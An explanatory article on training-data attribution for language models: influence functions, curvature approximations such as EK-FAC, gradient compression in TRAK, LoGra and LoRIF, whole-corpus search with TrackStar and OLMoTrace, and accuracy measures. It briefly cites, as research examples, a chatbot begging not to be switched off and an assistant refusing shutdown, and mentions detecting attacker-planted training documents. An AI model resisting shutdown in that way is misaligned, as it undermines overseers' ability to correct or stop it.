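# Can training-data attribution scale to frontier language-model pretraining?

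## What does training-data attribution compute, and what does it cost?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. For a language model, the output is usually text, such as an answer, a false statement or a refusal. Researchers use the estimates to debug models, choose better training data and look for documents that an attacker planted in the corpus. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) also proposes using them to investigate how a model arrives at a reply. For example, when a chatbot begs its user not to switch it off, it might be combining passages from its training set or drawing on a detailed model of the world. A list of the documents that most affected the reply would be evidence for one explanation or the other.

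A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building one, developers run a huge corpus of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) better. The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it. For text, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. The gradient of the loss is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most increase it, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Attribution starts from a query, the output whose training sources someone wants to find. In practice, a query is a prompt plus a completion, and the number to explain is the log-probability of the completion.

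### What retraining would show

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa et al., 2021) defines a document's true influence on a query as the query's loss in a model retrained from scratch without the document, minus the query's loss in the model trained with it. A positive number means the document helped.

Nobody can compute this for a whole corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used a corpus of 365 million examples and 160 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. That corpus is small by current standards, but leaving out each example in turn would still take 365 million pretraining runs.

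Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data generally produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. A single retraining therefore reveals little, because the effect of one document among millions is usually too small to distinguish from this variation without averaging over many runs. Even this average is not quite what most people want. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that standard methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, whereas a user often wants to know how an example affected a particular model.

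Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that someone who has only the finished model can measure its sensitivity to a training example, but not the example's contribution. Sensitivity here means how the model would change under some further training with the example, compared with the same further training without it.

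### The influence function

An influence function replaces retraining with calculus. The technique comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. It gives the rate at which the query's output would change if one training example counted slightly more in the loss:

influence of example z on query q = −(gradient of q's output) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of z's loss)

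The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes the loss's curvature. Multiplying the training gradient by the inverse of H predicts how the parameters move. They move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data constrain them there, and far in directions where it is nearly flat. The query gradient then converts this movement into a change in the output. Multiplying the result by 1/N estimates the effect of adding one example to a set of N, and multiplying it by −1/N estimates the effect of removing one.

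A model with one parameter illustrates the arithmetic. It predicts the same number θ for every data point, the data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on a point x is ½(θ − x)². The total loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 3. To predict how θ would shift if the 6 were removed, we divide the gradient of that point's loss at θ = 3, which is 3 − 6 = −3, by H, the second derivative of the total loss. Each of the four points adds 1 to H, so H = 4 and the predicted shift is −3/4 = −0.75. The true shift is −1, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

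The first-order estimate of −0.75 is off by a quarter because the formula keeps the curvature at 4, its value with the 6 still present. Removing the 6 leaves three points and lowers the curvature to 3, and dividing by 3 gives exactly −1. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by multiplying the score by 1/(1 − h), where h is the fraction of the curvature that the example itself supplies. Here h is ¼, so the corrected score is −0.75 × 4/3 = −1.

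The correction would be negligible with a million data points and one parameter, but it can matter when a model has more parameters than examples, because one example can then supply much of the curvature in some direction. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data from logistic regression classifiers of images, emails and sounds. They found that plain influence functions typically underestimated the effect, while the corrected ones tracked it closely. The size of the error may be different for a language model.

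The formula makes two more errors in the same toy example. It treats the query's loss, too, as a straight line. If the query is the number 2, with loss ½(θ − 2)², then at θ = 3 the loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 lowers the loss by 0.75, to −0.25. This loss can't be negative, and it actually falls to zero. The formula also predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the influence scores of its examples. The 3 has a gradient of zero at θ = 3, so the predicted shift in θ for removing both the 3 and the 6 is still −0.75. The true shift is −1.5, from 3 to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

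### Three separate costs

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that makes 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the matrix is too large to store or invert directly. Koh and Liang used an iterative method to approximate the product of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, and a single vector. Each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often take thousands of steps. If we multiply the query gradient by H⁻¹ and then compare the result with every training gradient, we only need to compute this product once per query, rather than once per training example. With later approximations, such as Arnoldi iteration and EK-FAC, this step takes little compute.

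Computing a gradient for every training example takes the same forward and backward pass that the example needed during training. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate that searching a whole corpus costs about as much as pretraining, which in 2023 meant millions of dollars. A naive implementation would repeat that expense for each query. A better approximation of the Hessian would not remove this cost, which grows in proportion to the size of the model and the corpus. A laboratory that could afford to train the model might be able to afford one more pass over the data, but an outside auditor almost certainly could not.

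Saving the gradients would avoid recomputing them for later queries, but each gradient contains one number for every model parameter. At two bytes per number, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, and 365 million of them would take up nearly 6 exabytes (6 million terabytes). Grosse and colleagues found that loading such gradients from disk was slower than recomputing them. The usual remedy is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it while roughly preserving dot products.

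Even the shortened gradients take up a lot of storage. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method's projected gradients took up 575 gibibytes for GPT-2-small (only 124 million parameters) and about 233,000 training examples. A batch of queries took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading the gradients. A method that recomputed the gradients instead of storing them took 20 hours.

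### Networks without a unique optimum

The formula's derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Large networks have many equally good parameter settings, so the loss has zero curvature in some directions and H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, which leaves directions of negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the classical formula as undefined under these conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that the original version performs poorly in practice.

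Before they had a justification for doing so, practitioners replaced H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature for the usual losses, and added a small positive number, the damping, to the curvature in every direction. The resulting matrix always has an inverse, but the scores change. In the toy example, adding damping of 2 to the curvature of 4 would shrink the predicted shift from −0.75 to −0.5.

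Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the patched formula estimates. They named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It starts from the finished model, however incomplete its training, and looks for nearby parameters that minimise the sum of three terms:

- the gap between the new and the old predictions on the training data (the Bregman divergence, which for the squared loss above is half the squared difference)
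- minus the loss on the chosen example, times a small weight, which pushes the model to do worse on that example
- a penalty on the distance from the old parameters, which corresponds to the damping.

The PBRF describes how a finished model changes when it is adjusted to increase its loss on one example while changing as little else as possible. When the example's weight is zero, the finished model is already the best solution, so the derivative can be taken at an optimum, as the influence calculation requires.

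To measure how much this differs from retraining, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from the training data of several networks. For handwritten-digit classifiers, they compared the predicted change in test loss with the change after retraining from scratch, after retraining from the trained parameters, and under the PBRF. The rank correlations were as follows.

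| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Agreement with retraining from scratch is close to zero. Twenty deletions is a small sample, and some of the mismatch is probably the run-to-run noise that Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe. But Bae and colleagues traced most of the gap to three differences in what the two procedures compute: the starting point, the damping, and the extra training that an unfinished network receives during retraining. The straight-line approximation and the imprecise inversion contributed much less.

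Researchers disagree about whether the PBRF is worth estimating. Bae and colleagues argue that it is good enough for many practical tasks, such as finding mislabelled examples, and that the effect of extra training is a nuisance anyway. But the PBRF describes only small changes around the final parameters. If a document mattered because it set off some reorganisation early in training, the score could miss it, and Grosse and colleagues expect such failures. They checked their scores against the PBRF but left open how well the PBRF reflects training.

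Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend the influence formula differently. They follow a training run update by update and differentiate each step with respect to the weight of one example. Under certain assumptions, this calculation approaches the influence formula over a long run, even if the loss has no single lowest point. This reconnects the formula with actual training, though pretraining runs that stop early may be too short for the result to apply.

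### Measuring accuracy

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct check on a set of attribution scores, but also the first to become impractical as training runs grow. Li and colleagues used it on GPT-2-small with just 1,024 training examples. They tested 50 deletions with 50 random seeds each, which took 2,550 training runs including the baselines with nothing deleted. The rank correlation between their scores and the measured effects of deletion was 0.40.

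The standard measure of attribution accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. The evaluator trains a model on each of many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, then predicts each model's output on a query by summing the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual outputs, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relation. In the GPT-2-small comparison by Li and colleagues, compressing one method's stored gradients from 575 to 36 gibibytes lowered its LDS from 0.31 to 0.14.

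Park and colleagues estimate that an LDS takes 100 to 500 trained models. Training noise increases the number of models needed and lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this noise in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* and give a formula for how much it lowers the score. By their formula, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 on a small image classifier with the usual five runs per subset, compared with 0.96 for GPT-2 on a small text corpus. Raw scores from different set-ups are therefore hard to compare. Their statistical correction achieves the usual accuracy with two to five times fewer runs. This reduction is useful for GPT-2, but cutting 500 pretraining runs to 100 would still not make an LDS feasible for a frontier model.

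Large-scale studies have therefore used the tail-patch score of Chang and colleagues. They train the finished model for one more step on a single example that the method ranked highly, and record the change in the probability of the query's completion. They then average this change over the ten top-ranked examples and over all queries. The score requires no retraining, and Li and colleagues used it for models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, where they considered the LDS infeasible. But it is a weaker test, because it measures what an example would do to the model now, which is close to what gradient methods already compute, and does not show what the example did during pretraining. It also does not check the examples that the method ranked low.

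### Contributive and corroborative attribution

"Attribution" has a second meaning in language-model research. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source contributive if it was in the training data and helped cause the output. A corroborative source supports or matches the output, whether or not the model trained on it. The paper's simplest corroborative test, exact match, checks whether the output's words appear verbatim in the source. OLMoTrace, which searches a training corpus for such matches, is corroborative in this sense.

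The documents that support an answer can differ from those that influence it. If a thousand documents state the same fact, each corroborates it, but deleting any one may change the model's answer very little. Chang and colleagues also found that many of the examples with high influence on a factual answer never stated the fact, and instead reinforced a common name or the kind of answer that such a question usually gets. In their tests, an ordinary keyword search was better than the gradient method at finding passages that contain the fact, but worse at finding passages that change the model's prediction. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions on pretraining data, likewise reports that high-scoring examples are relevant on average but do not always have the property the query was meant to trace. Checking whether the top-ranked documents look relevant is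 therefore a poor test of whether the scores measure causal influence correctly.

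## How were influence scores made affordable for large models?

Researchers first tackled the cost of inverting the Hessian. Most of the later work has gone into computing and storing the training gradients.

### Keeping the directions of highest curvature

The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the curvature in that direction. If we know them, we can easily apply the inverse Hessian to a gradient by splitting the gradient into its components along the eigenvectors and dividing each component by the matching eigenvalue. But the Hessian has as many eigenvectors as the model has parameters, so nobody can compute them all for a large model. Schioppa and colleagues used Arnoldi iteration, a technique from 1951, to find only the ones with the largest eigenvalues.

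1. Pick a random direction in parameter space, multiply it by the Hessian, multiply the result by the Hessian again, and so on 200 times. Standard software can do this without ever writing the Hessian out, and Schioppa and colleagues used a batch of just 512 examples for each multiplication.
2. After each multiplication, subtract whatever part of the new vector points along the earlier ones. This leaves a set of perpendicular directions.
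3. Write the Hessian as a small matrix in terms of these directions, compute that matrix's eigenvectors, and keep the few with the largest eigenvalues.
4. For each query and each training example, compute the gradient's components along the kept directions only. Divide one set of components by the eigenvalues and take the dot product with the other.

Steps 1 to 3 run once per model, and step 4 never forms a full gradient, so it needs little memory. On a small digit classifier, scoring was about 10,000 times faster than with the iterative method of Koh and Liang. But every training example still needs its own pass through the model.

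Schioppa and colleagues report results for models of up to 300 million parameters and datasets of up to 100 million examples, but in separate experiments. The 300-million-parameter model was an image classifier, and finding its top 200 eigenvalues took 15 hours on a four-core TPU (Google's AI chip). In the other experiment, they used a smaller translation model to score 100 million German–English sentence pairs from the web, at 2.2 million pairs an hour.

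The translation experiment measured each pair's self-influence, meaning its estimated effect on the model's loss on that same pair, and did not trace any outputs to their sources. It assumed that garbled pairs score high. New models reached a BLEU score (overlap with human translations, out of 100) of 17.8 when trained on all the pairs, 22.6 when trained on data from conventional filtering rules, and 30.8 when trained on the 10% with the lowest self-influence. Selecting pairs with a version of the method that ignored curvature and compared gradients along ten random directions gave 28.6, so accounting for curvature (the Hessian) added only about two points.

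Step 3 is also open to doubt, because dividing by the eigenvalues magnifies the directions of low curvature, which Arnoldi iteration discards. Schioppa and colleagues argued that this loses little, since estimates along these directions are very noisy. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*. They ranked 500 training examples for each of ten queries and compared the rankings with those from conjugate gradient, a slower iterative solver that they treated as ground truth. Arnoldi iteration had a rank correlation of 0.07, worse than the 0.22 from a plain dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. EK-FAC, the method described next, had 0.61 and took 3.6 seconds per query instead of 235. The model had only about 1.6 million parameters, and the comparison measures how well each method computes the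 influence formula, not how well it predicts retraining.

### Factoring the curvature of each layer

Grosse and colleagues kept all the directions and simplified the curvature matrix instead. Their method, eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), relies on the structure of a network's linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a weight matrix. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for each weight is one entry of a times one entry of g. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but the 8,192 numbers in a and g determine its whole gradient on one token.

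The Gauss–Newton matrix, which replaces the Hessian, would still have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries for this layer. EK-FAC approximates it as follows.

1. Ignore interactions between layers, so that each layer has a separate curvature matrix.
2. Run the model over a sample of text and record two averages for each layer: A, the average of aaᵀ, and S, the average of ggᵀ. The gradients g here come from next tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, because this is what makes the average match the Gauss–Newton matrix.
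3. Assume that a and g are statistically independent. The layer's curvature is then the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so we only have to deal with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, and multiplying the paired eigenvalues gives its eigenvalues.
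5. Keep these eigenvectors, but replace each eigenvalue with the measured average of the squared gradient along that eigenvector.
6. For each query, split the gradient into components along the eigenvectors, divide each by its corrected eigenvalue plus the damping, and convert the result back.

A layer with a single weight shows what step 5 corrects. Suppose that a and g are both 1 on one token and both 3 on another. The averages of a² and g² are both 5, so step 3 estimates the curvature as 5 × 5 = 25. The actual average of the squared gradient is higher, (1 + 81)/2 = 41, because large inputs and large output gradients occur together. Step 5 measures this average directly. In a real layer, it corrects the curvature along each eigenvector but doesn't change the eigenvectors, which still rely on the independence assumption.

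Steps 1 to 5 run once per model, after which each query needs only some matrix multiplications. The main added requirement is memory. Bao and colleagues calculate that, for a typical layer of the kind Grosse and colleagues analysed, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues take up 5.25 times as much memory as the weights. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues had to divide the matrices within each layer into smaller blocks, which is a further approximation.

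They applied EK-FAC to language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They analysed only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. In the small model that Bao and colleagues tested, leaving out attention lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.52.

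Grosse and colleagues checked the scores against the proximal Bregman response function, the small adjustment to a finished model that the damped formula approximates. On several small networks and the 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as Koh and Liang's method and more accurate than a plain dot product. They did not repeat the check on the three larger models, so the evidence for the 52-billion-parameter scores is mostly that the top results look sensible.

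### Searching with fewer gradients

EK-FAC does not reduce the number of training gradients that must be computed. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to address this. The simpler was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF, a keyword-search technique that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. They then computed gradients only for the 10,000 highest-ranked sequences.

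Keyword filtering takes little compute, but it relies on influential text looking like the query. One of their queries was a reply in which an assistant refuses to be shut down. In an unfiltered search, the top results for the 52-billion-parameter model included a story about a man close to death in a desert. The story shares few words with the query, so a keyword filter would probably have missed it. Bao and colleagues instead filtered by similarity of meaning, using text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning). This should catch more paraphrases, but it still rules out passages as irrelevant before computing their influence.

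The other approach, query batching, computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries before discarding it. But holding all the query gradients takes a lot of memory. Grosse and colleagues multiplied each layer's query gradient by the inverse curvature, then compressed the result into a rank-32 approximation, which is the product of two thin matrices, one with 32 columns and the other with 32 rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, this takes 64 times less space, and the influence scores barely changed. Hundreds of queries could then share one pass over the training data.

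With query batching, they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens. They chose this number by extrapolating from smaller scans, which suggested that, for most queries, 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain as many highly influential ones as the keyword filter found. This was only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and a new batch of queries would need another scan.

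### Making gradients small enough to store

If the gradients were small enough to store on disk, a laboratory could compute them in one pass over the corpus and reuse them for any number of queries. Park and colleagues used random projection to shrink the gradients in TRAK, which works in five steps.

1. Replace the model with a straight-line approximation around its final parameters. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the original model's output.
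2. Shorten each gradient to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to exactly zero, because earlier work had found that each output depends on few training examples.

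The formula in step 3 closely resembles the influence function:

score of example z for query q = φ(q)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ(z) · (1 − p)

Here φ(q) and φ(z) are the shortened gradients, Φ is the table of shortened gradients for all training examples, and p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer on z. The matrix to invert is only k × k. The textbook version also includes a 1/(1 − h) correction for an example's own share of the curvature, but Park and colleagues found that it made little difference and left it out.

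TRAK's scores were about as accurate as those of datamodels, an earlier method that trains thousands of models on random subsets of the training data. TRAK took on average less than a hundredth of the compute. The averaging in step 4 reduces the effect of training noise but requires several trained models. To save compute, Park and colleagues suggest using several checkpoints from one training run instead. Their largest language model was a 300-million-parameter version of mT5, which they fine-tuned on a dataset of facts.

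The size of the random matrix keeps TRAK from scaling much further. The matrix has a row for every parameter and a column for every number kept. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) put its size at 128 terabytes for 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 columns. When they tried TRAK and Arnoldi iteration on models with more than a billion parameters, both ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

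The LoGra method uses the same property of linear layers as EK-FAC. The gradient on each token is a product of two vectors, the layer's input and its output gradient. LoGra shortens each vector with a separate small random matrix, multiplies the shortened vectors together, and adds up the results over the tokens. This gives a valid projection of the full gradient without computing the full gradient. For the 8-billion-parameter example, the projection matrices shrink from 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte.

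Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with 1 billion tokens of web text. With the gradients stored, one A100 GPU compared about 79,000 pairs of queries and training examples per second. EK-FAC, which had to recompute the gradients, compared 12 per second. The 6,500-fold speed-up and fivefold memory saving that they also report in the version published in 2025 come from this comparison. They estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours to score 256 queries.

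The comparison somewhat overstates LoGra's advantage, because the EK-FAC runs handled only four queries at a time. Query batching would use each gradient for many more queries. The speed-up also leaves out LoGra's initial pass over the data, which would take about 59 GPU-hours at the reported 4,696 tokens per second.

The stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes, and Choe and colleagues say that storage, not compute, limited the size of their dataset. Llama 3's pretraining corpus has 15 trillion tokens, 15,000 times as many as their dataset. If storage and compute grow in proportion to the number of tokens, covering the corpus would take about 52 petabytes and almost 890,000 A100-hours. The compute would cost roughly $3.5 million at their quoted price of $4 an hour. They also did not know which documents Llama 3 had trained on, and assumed that these included most of their sample.

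Choe and colleagues measured accuracy only on small models, including GPT-2, where LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other methods they tested. For Llama 3, they inspected the top results by eye. They used random matrices for the large models. They also tested matrices that favour directions of high curvature, which helped on the image classifiers but hurt on GPT-2. They attribute the worse GPT-2 results to a curvature approximation designed for simpler networks.

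### What compression costs in accuracy

LoGra becomes more accurate as it keeps more numbers per gradient, but storage grows in proportion to how many it keeps. Li and colleagues designed LoRIF to improve accuracy with less added storage. LoRIF starts from LoGra's projected gradients, which form a small matrix for each layer, and compresses them in two ways.

- It stores each matrix as a product of two thin ones. For a GPT-2 layer with a 384 × 96 projected gradient, the crudest version (rank 1) stores 480 numbers instead of 36,864.
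- It computes only the leading eigenvectors of the curvature matrix and treats the curvature in every other direction as equal to the damping. Unlike Arnoldi iteration, it therefore still counts the gradient's components in those other directions.

The savings let LoRIF start from a larger projection. Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2-small with 487 queries and measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

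| Method | LDS | Stored data | Preparation | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB (curvature only) | 7 hours | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 6 hours | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, large | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 37 minutes | 211 seconds |
| LoGra, medium | 0.21 | 144 GiB | 19 minutes | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 48 minutes | 26 seconds |

At an LDS of 0.21, LoRIF needs about a ninth of LoGra's storage. At the top of the LDS range, the advantage is much smaller and preparation takes ten times as long. Much of the remaining gap to EK-FAC comes from compressing the gradients. When Li and colleagues kept LoRIF's larger projection but stored the gradients without the thin-matrix compression, the LDS rose to 0.39, level with EK-FAC, and storage rose to 2,298 GiB. Curvature also matters, since a plain dot product of projected gradients scored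 only 0.06 with the same storage as the large version of LoGra.

Li and colleagues then applied LoRIF to two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B. They measured accuracy with the tail-patch score, but put all the top-ranked examples into a single extra training step instead of testing them one at a time.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF scored 0.99% with 647 GiB of storage, and LoGra scored 0.55% with 1,639 GiB. On the 70-billion-parameter model, LoRIF scored 0.39% with 1,335 GiB, and LoGra scored 0.18% with 1,815 GiB. Scores are not comparable across the two models, because the extra step used 8 examples for the smaller model and 48 for the larger.

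Both runs covered only fine-tuning data, the much smaller set of example conversations on which developers train a model after pretraining. The OLMo run used 2.2 million examples, each cut off at 1,024 tokens, and the Apertus run used 3.8 million, each cut off at 512, so neither covered much more than 2 billion tokens. Preparation took about 70 hours on one H200 GPU for OLMo and 180 to 200 hours on two for Apertus. Nearly all of this time went to the gradient pass, which LoRIF does not shorten. Li and colleagues list this pass as a limitation and leave pretraining-scale tests to future work.

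Better software can somewhat reduce the compute needed for the pass itself. *DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that can either build a layer's full gradient or leave it as separate inputs and output gradients. Both forms give the same scores, but the separate form usually needs fewer operations for short sequences and wide layers, and the full one for long sequences and large batches. The library estimates the number of operations for each layer and picks the form that needs fewer. On average it ran 3.2 times as fast as the best competing library. Liu and colleagues also used it to run several attribution methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 GPUs, in a speed test on 512 training sequences (about 262,000 tokens).

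## Has any method covered a whole pretraining corpus, and are the scores accurate?

In 2024, Chang and colleagues searched a whole pretraining corpus. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on English C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, then compared all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) with 5,415 factual queries, without filtering the corpus first. Text matching has covered a corpus almost 30 times larger, though it doesn't estimate influence. The later LoRIF experiments on large models covered only fine-tuning data.

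### A gradient search over 160 billion tokens

The method, TrackStar, stores a shortened gradient for every passage, using the same kind of projection as LoGra. Without corrections, a few kinds of passage score highly for any query. TrackStar corrects for this in four steps.

1. Divide each entry of the gradient by its typical size, which the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) already tracks during training.
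2. Project the result down to 65,536 numbers.
3. Apply an approximate inverse Hessian, which gives less weight to directions where gradients are usually large. Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the queries, which share phrases such as "is located in the following country". This suppresses about 1,000 directions that mostly reflect the shared wording.
4. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts.

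An example with two-number gradients shows why step 4 matters. If the query's gradient is (1, 0), a long, rambling passage with gradient (10, 10) has a dot product of 10 with it, while a short passage with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 1. Scaling each gradient to length 1 changes the scores to 0.71 and 1, so the short passage ranks first.

The table gives each method's tail-patch score and the share of queries for which at least one of the ten top-ranked passages stated the fact.

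| Method | Tail-patch score | Fact stated in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.83% | 84.5% |
| Text embeddings | 0.54% | 82.6% |
| Gradients, steps 1 and 2 only | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Gradients, without step 3 | 1.95% | 39.3% |
| TrackStar | 2.11% | 51.5% |

Most of the improvement over plain gradients comes from scaling them to length 1. The tail-patch score somewhat favours gradient methods such as TrackStar. Still, in a separate test on Wikipedia, even sentences known to state the fact scored only 0.52%, against 0.90% for the text TrackStar retrieved.

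For facts that C4 mentions 100 to 1,000 times, close to 40% of TrackStar's top results stated the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of a name in it. For example, the top result for a query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was about a professor whose first name is Alemayehu. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, perhaps by guessing from the name. Other results were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast for a query about where Cadillac was founded.

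TrackStar did worse on the most common facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training. If so, any method that uses only the finished model will tend to miss the documents the model learned these facts from.

Success on a small search may not carry over to a large one. In the TrackStar paper's tests, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when searching 300 distractors per query (1 would mean that a sentence stating the fact always came first). This fell to 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. The paper attributes the failure to TRAK's choice of gradient and its lack of scaling, which TrackStar fixes, but the small test had not revealed the problem.

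### Exact matching over trillions of tokens

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its OLMo models along with their training data, built a system that searches all of that data for exact matches to text in a model's response. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the system covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It traces a response of about 460 tokens in 4.46 seconds on average, using one machine with 40 terabytes of solid-state storage and no GPU.

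OLMoTrace is fast because it sorts the corpus in advance. It puts the texts that start at every position in the corpus in alphabetical order. To find the longest match for a phrase, it looks up where the phrase would fall in that order. The longest match must be next to that place, because alphabetical order groups texts that begin the same way. OLMoTrace therefore needs only one lookup per token of the response, and the lookups can run in parallel. It then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by keyword relevance.

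Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. The model may have learned the same phrase from a paraphrase or put it together from common parts. In *STRIDE*, for example, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on web text containing leaked maths problems, then used a text-similarity method to look for the leaked copies. The method found 90% of the copies of problems that the model had memorised and 94% of the copies of problems that it hadn't, so the matches showed that the problems had leaked but not whether the leak had affected the model.

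Exact matching also misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts a match, so longer snippets match only in short fragments that many files share. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method.

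### A gradient index for 15 trillion tokens

Below, we extrapolate from published figures to estimate what a gradient search would take for a 70-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's.

- **Storage:** LoRIF's most accurate index for Apertus-70B takes up 1,335 GiB for 3.8 million examples, or about 377 kilobytes each. Li and colleagues cut these examples off at 512 tokens. In pieces of that length, 15 trillion tokens make about 29 billion entries, which would take up 11 petabytes. With 4,096-token pieces, the index would shrink to 1.4 petabytes, because an entry takes up the same space however long its text is.
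- **Gradients:** A forward and backward pass takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the whole corpus would need 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The LoRIF gradient pass took 195 hours on two H200 GPUs for at most 1.9 billion tokens. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take at least 3 million GPU-hours.
- **Queries:** Searching the 1,335 GiB index took 844 seconds for a batch of 1,000 queries. Searching 11 petabytes at the same speed would take 75 days on one machine, or a little under two hours on 1,000 machines.

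TrackStar's 87-terabyte index for C4 would scale to about 8 petabytes for 15 trillion tokens, so the storage estimates roughly agree. The 1.4-petabyte estimate is less certain because each entry would combine the gradients from eight times as much text, and Li and colleagues did not test whether their compression still works well at that length.

A company that trains frontier models could probably afford the storage. The gradient pass is harder to justify, since it takes as much compute as another training run and the index works for only one version of the model. It would be worth doing only if the scores were accurate.

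### Accuracy against retraining

Dagli and colleagues measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for pretraining on models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 subsets of the training data and 500 queries for each model.

| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (TF-IDF) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Text embeddings (GTE) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
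| LoGra | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| STRIDE | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

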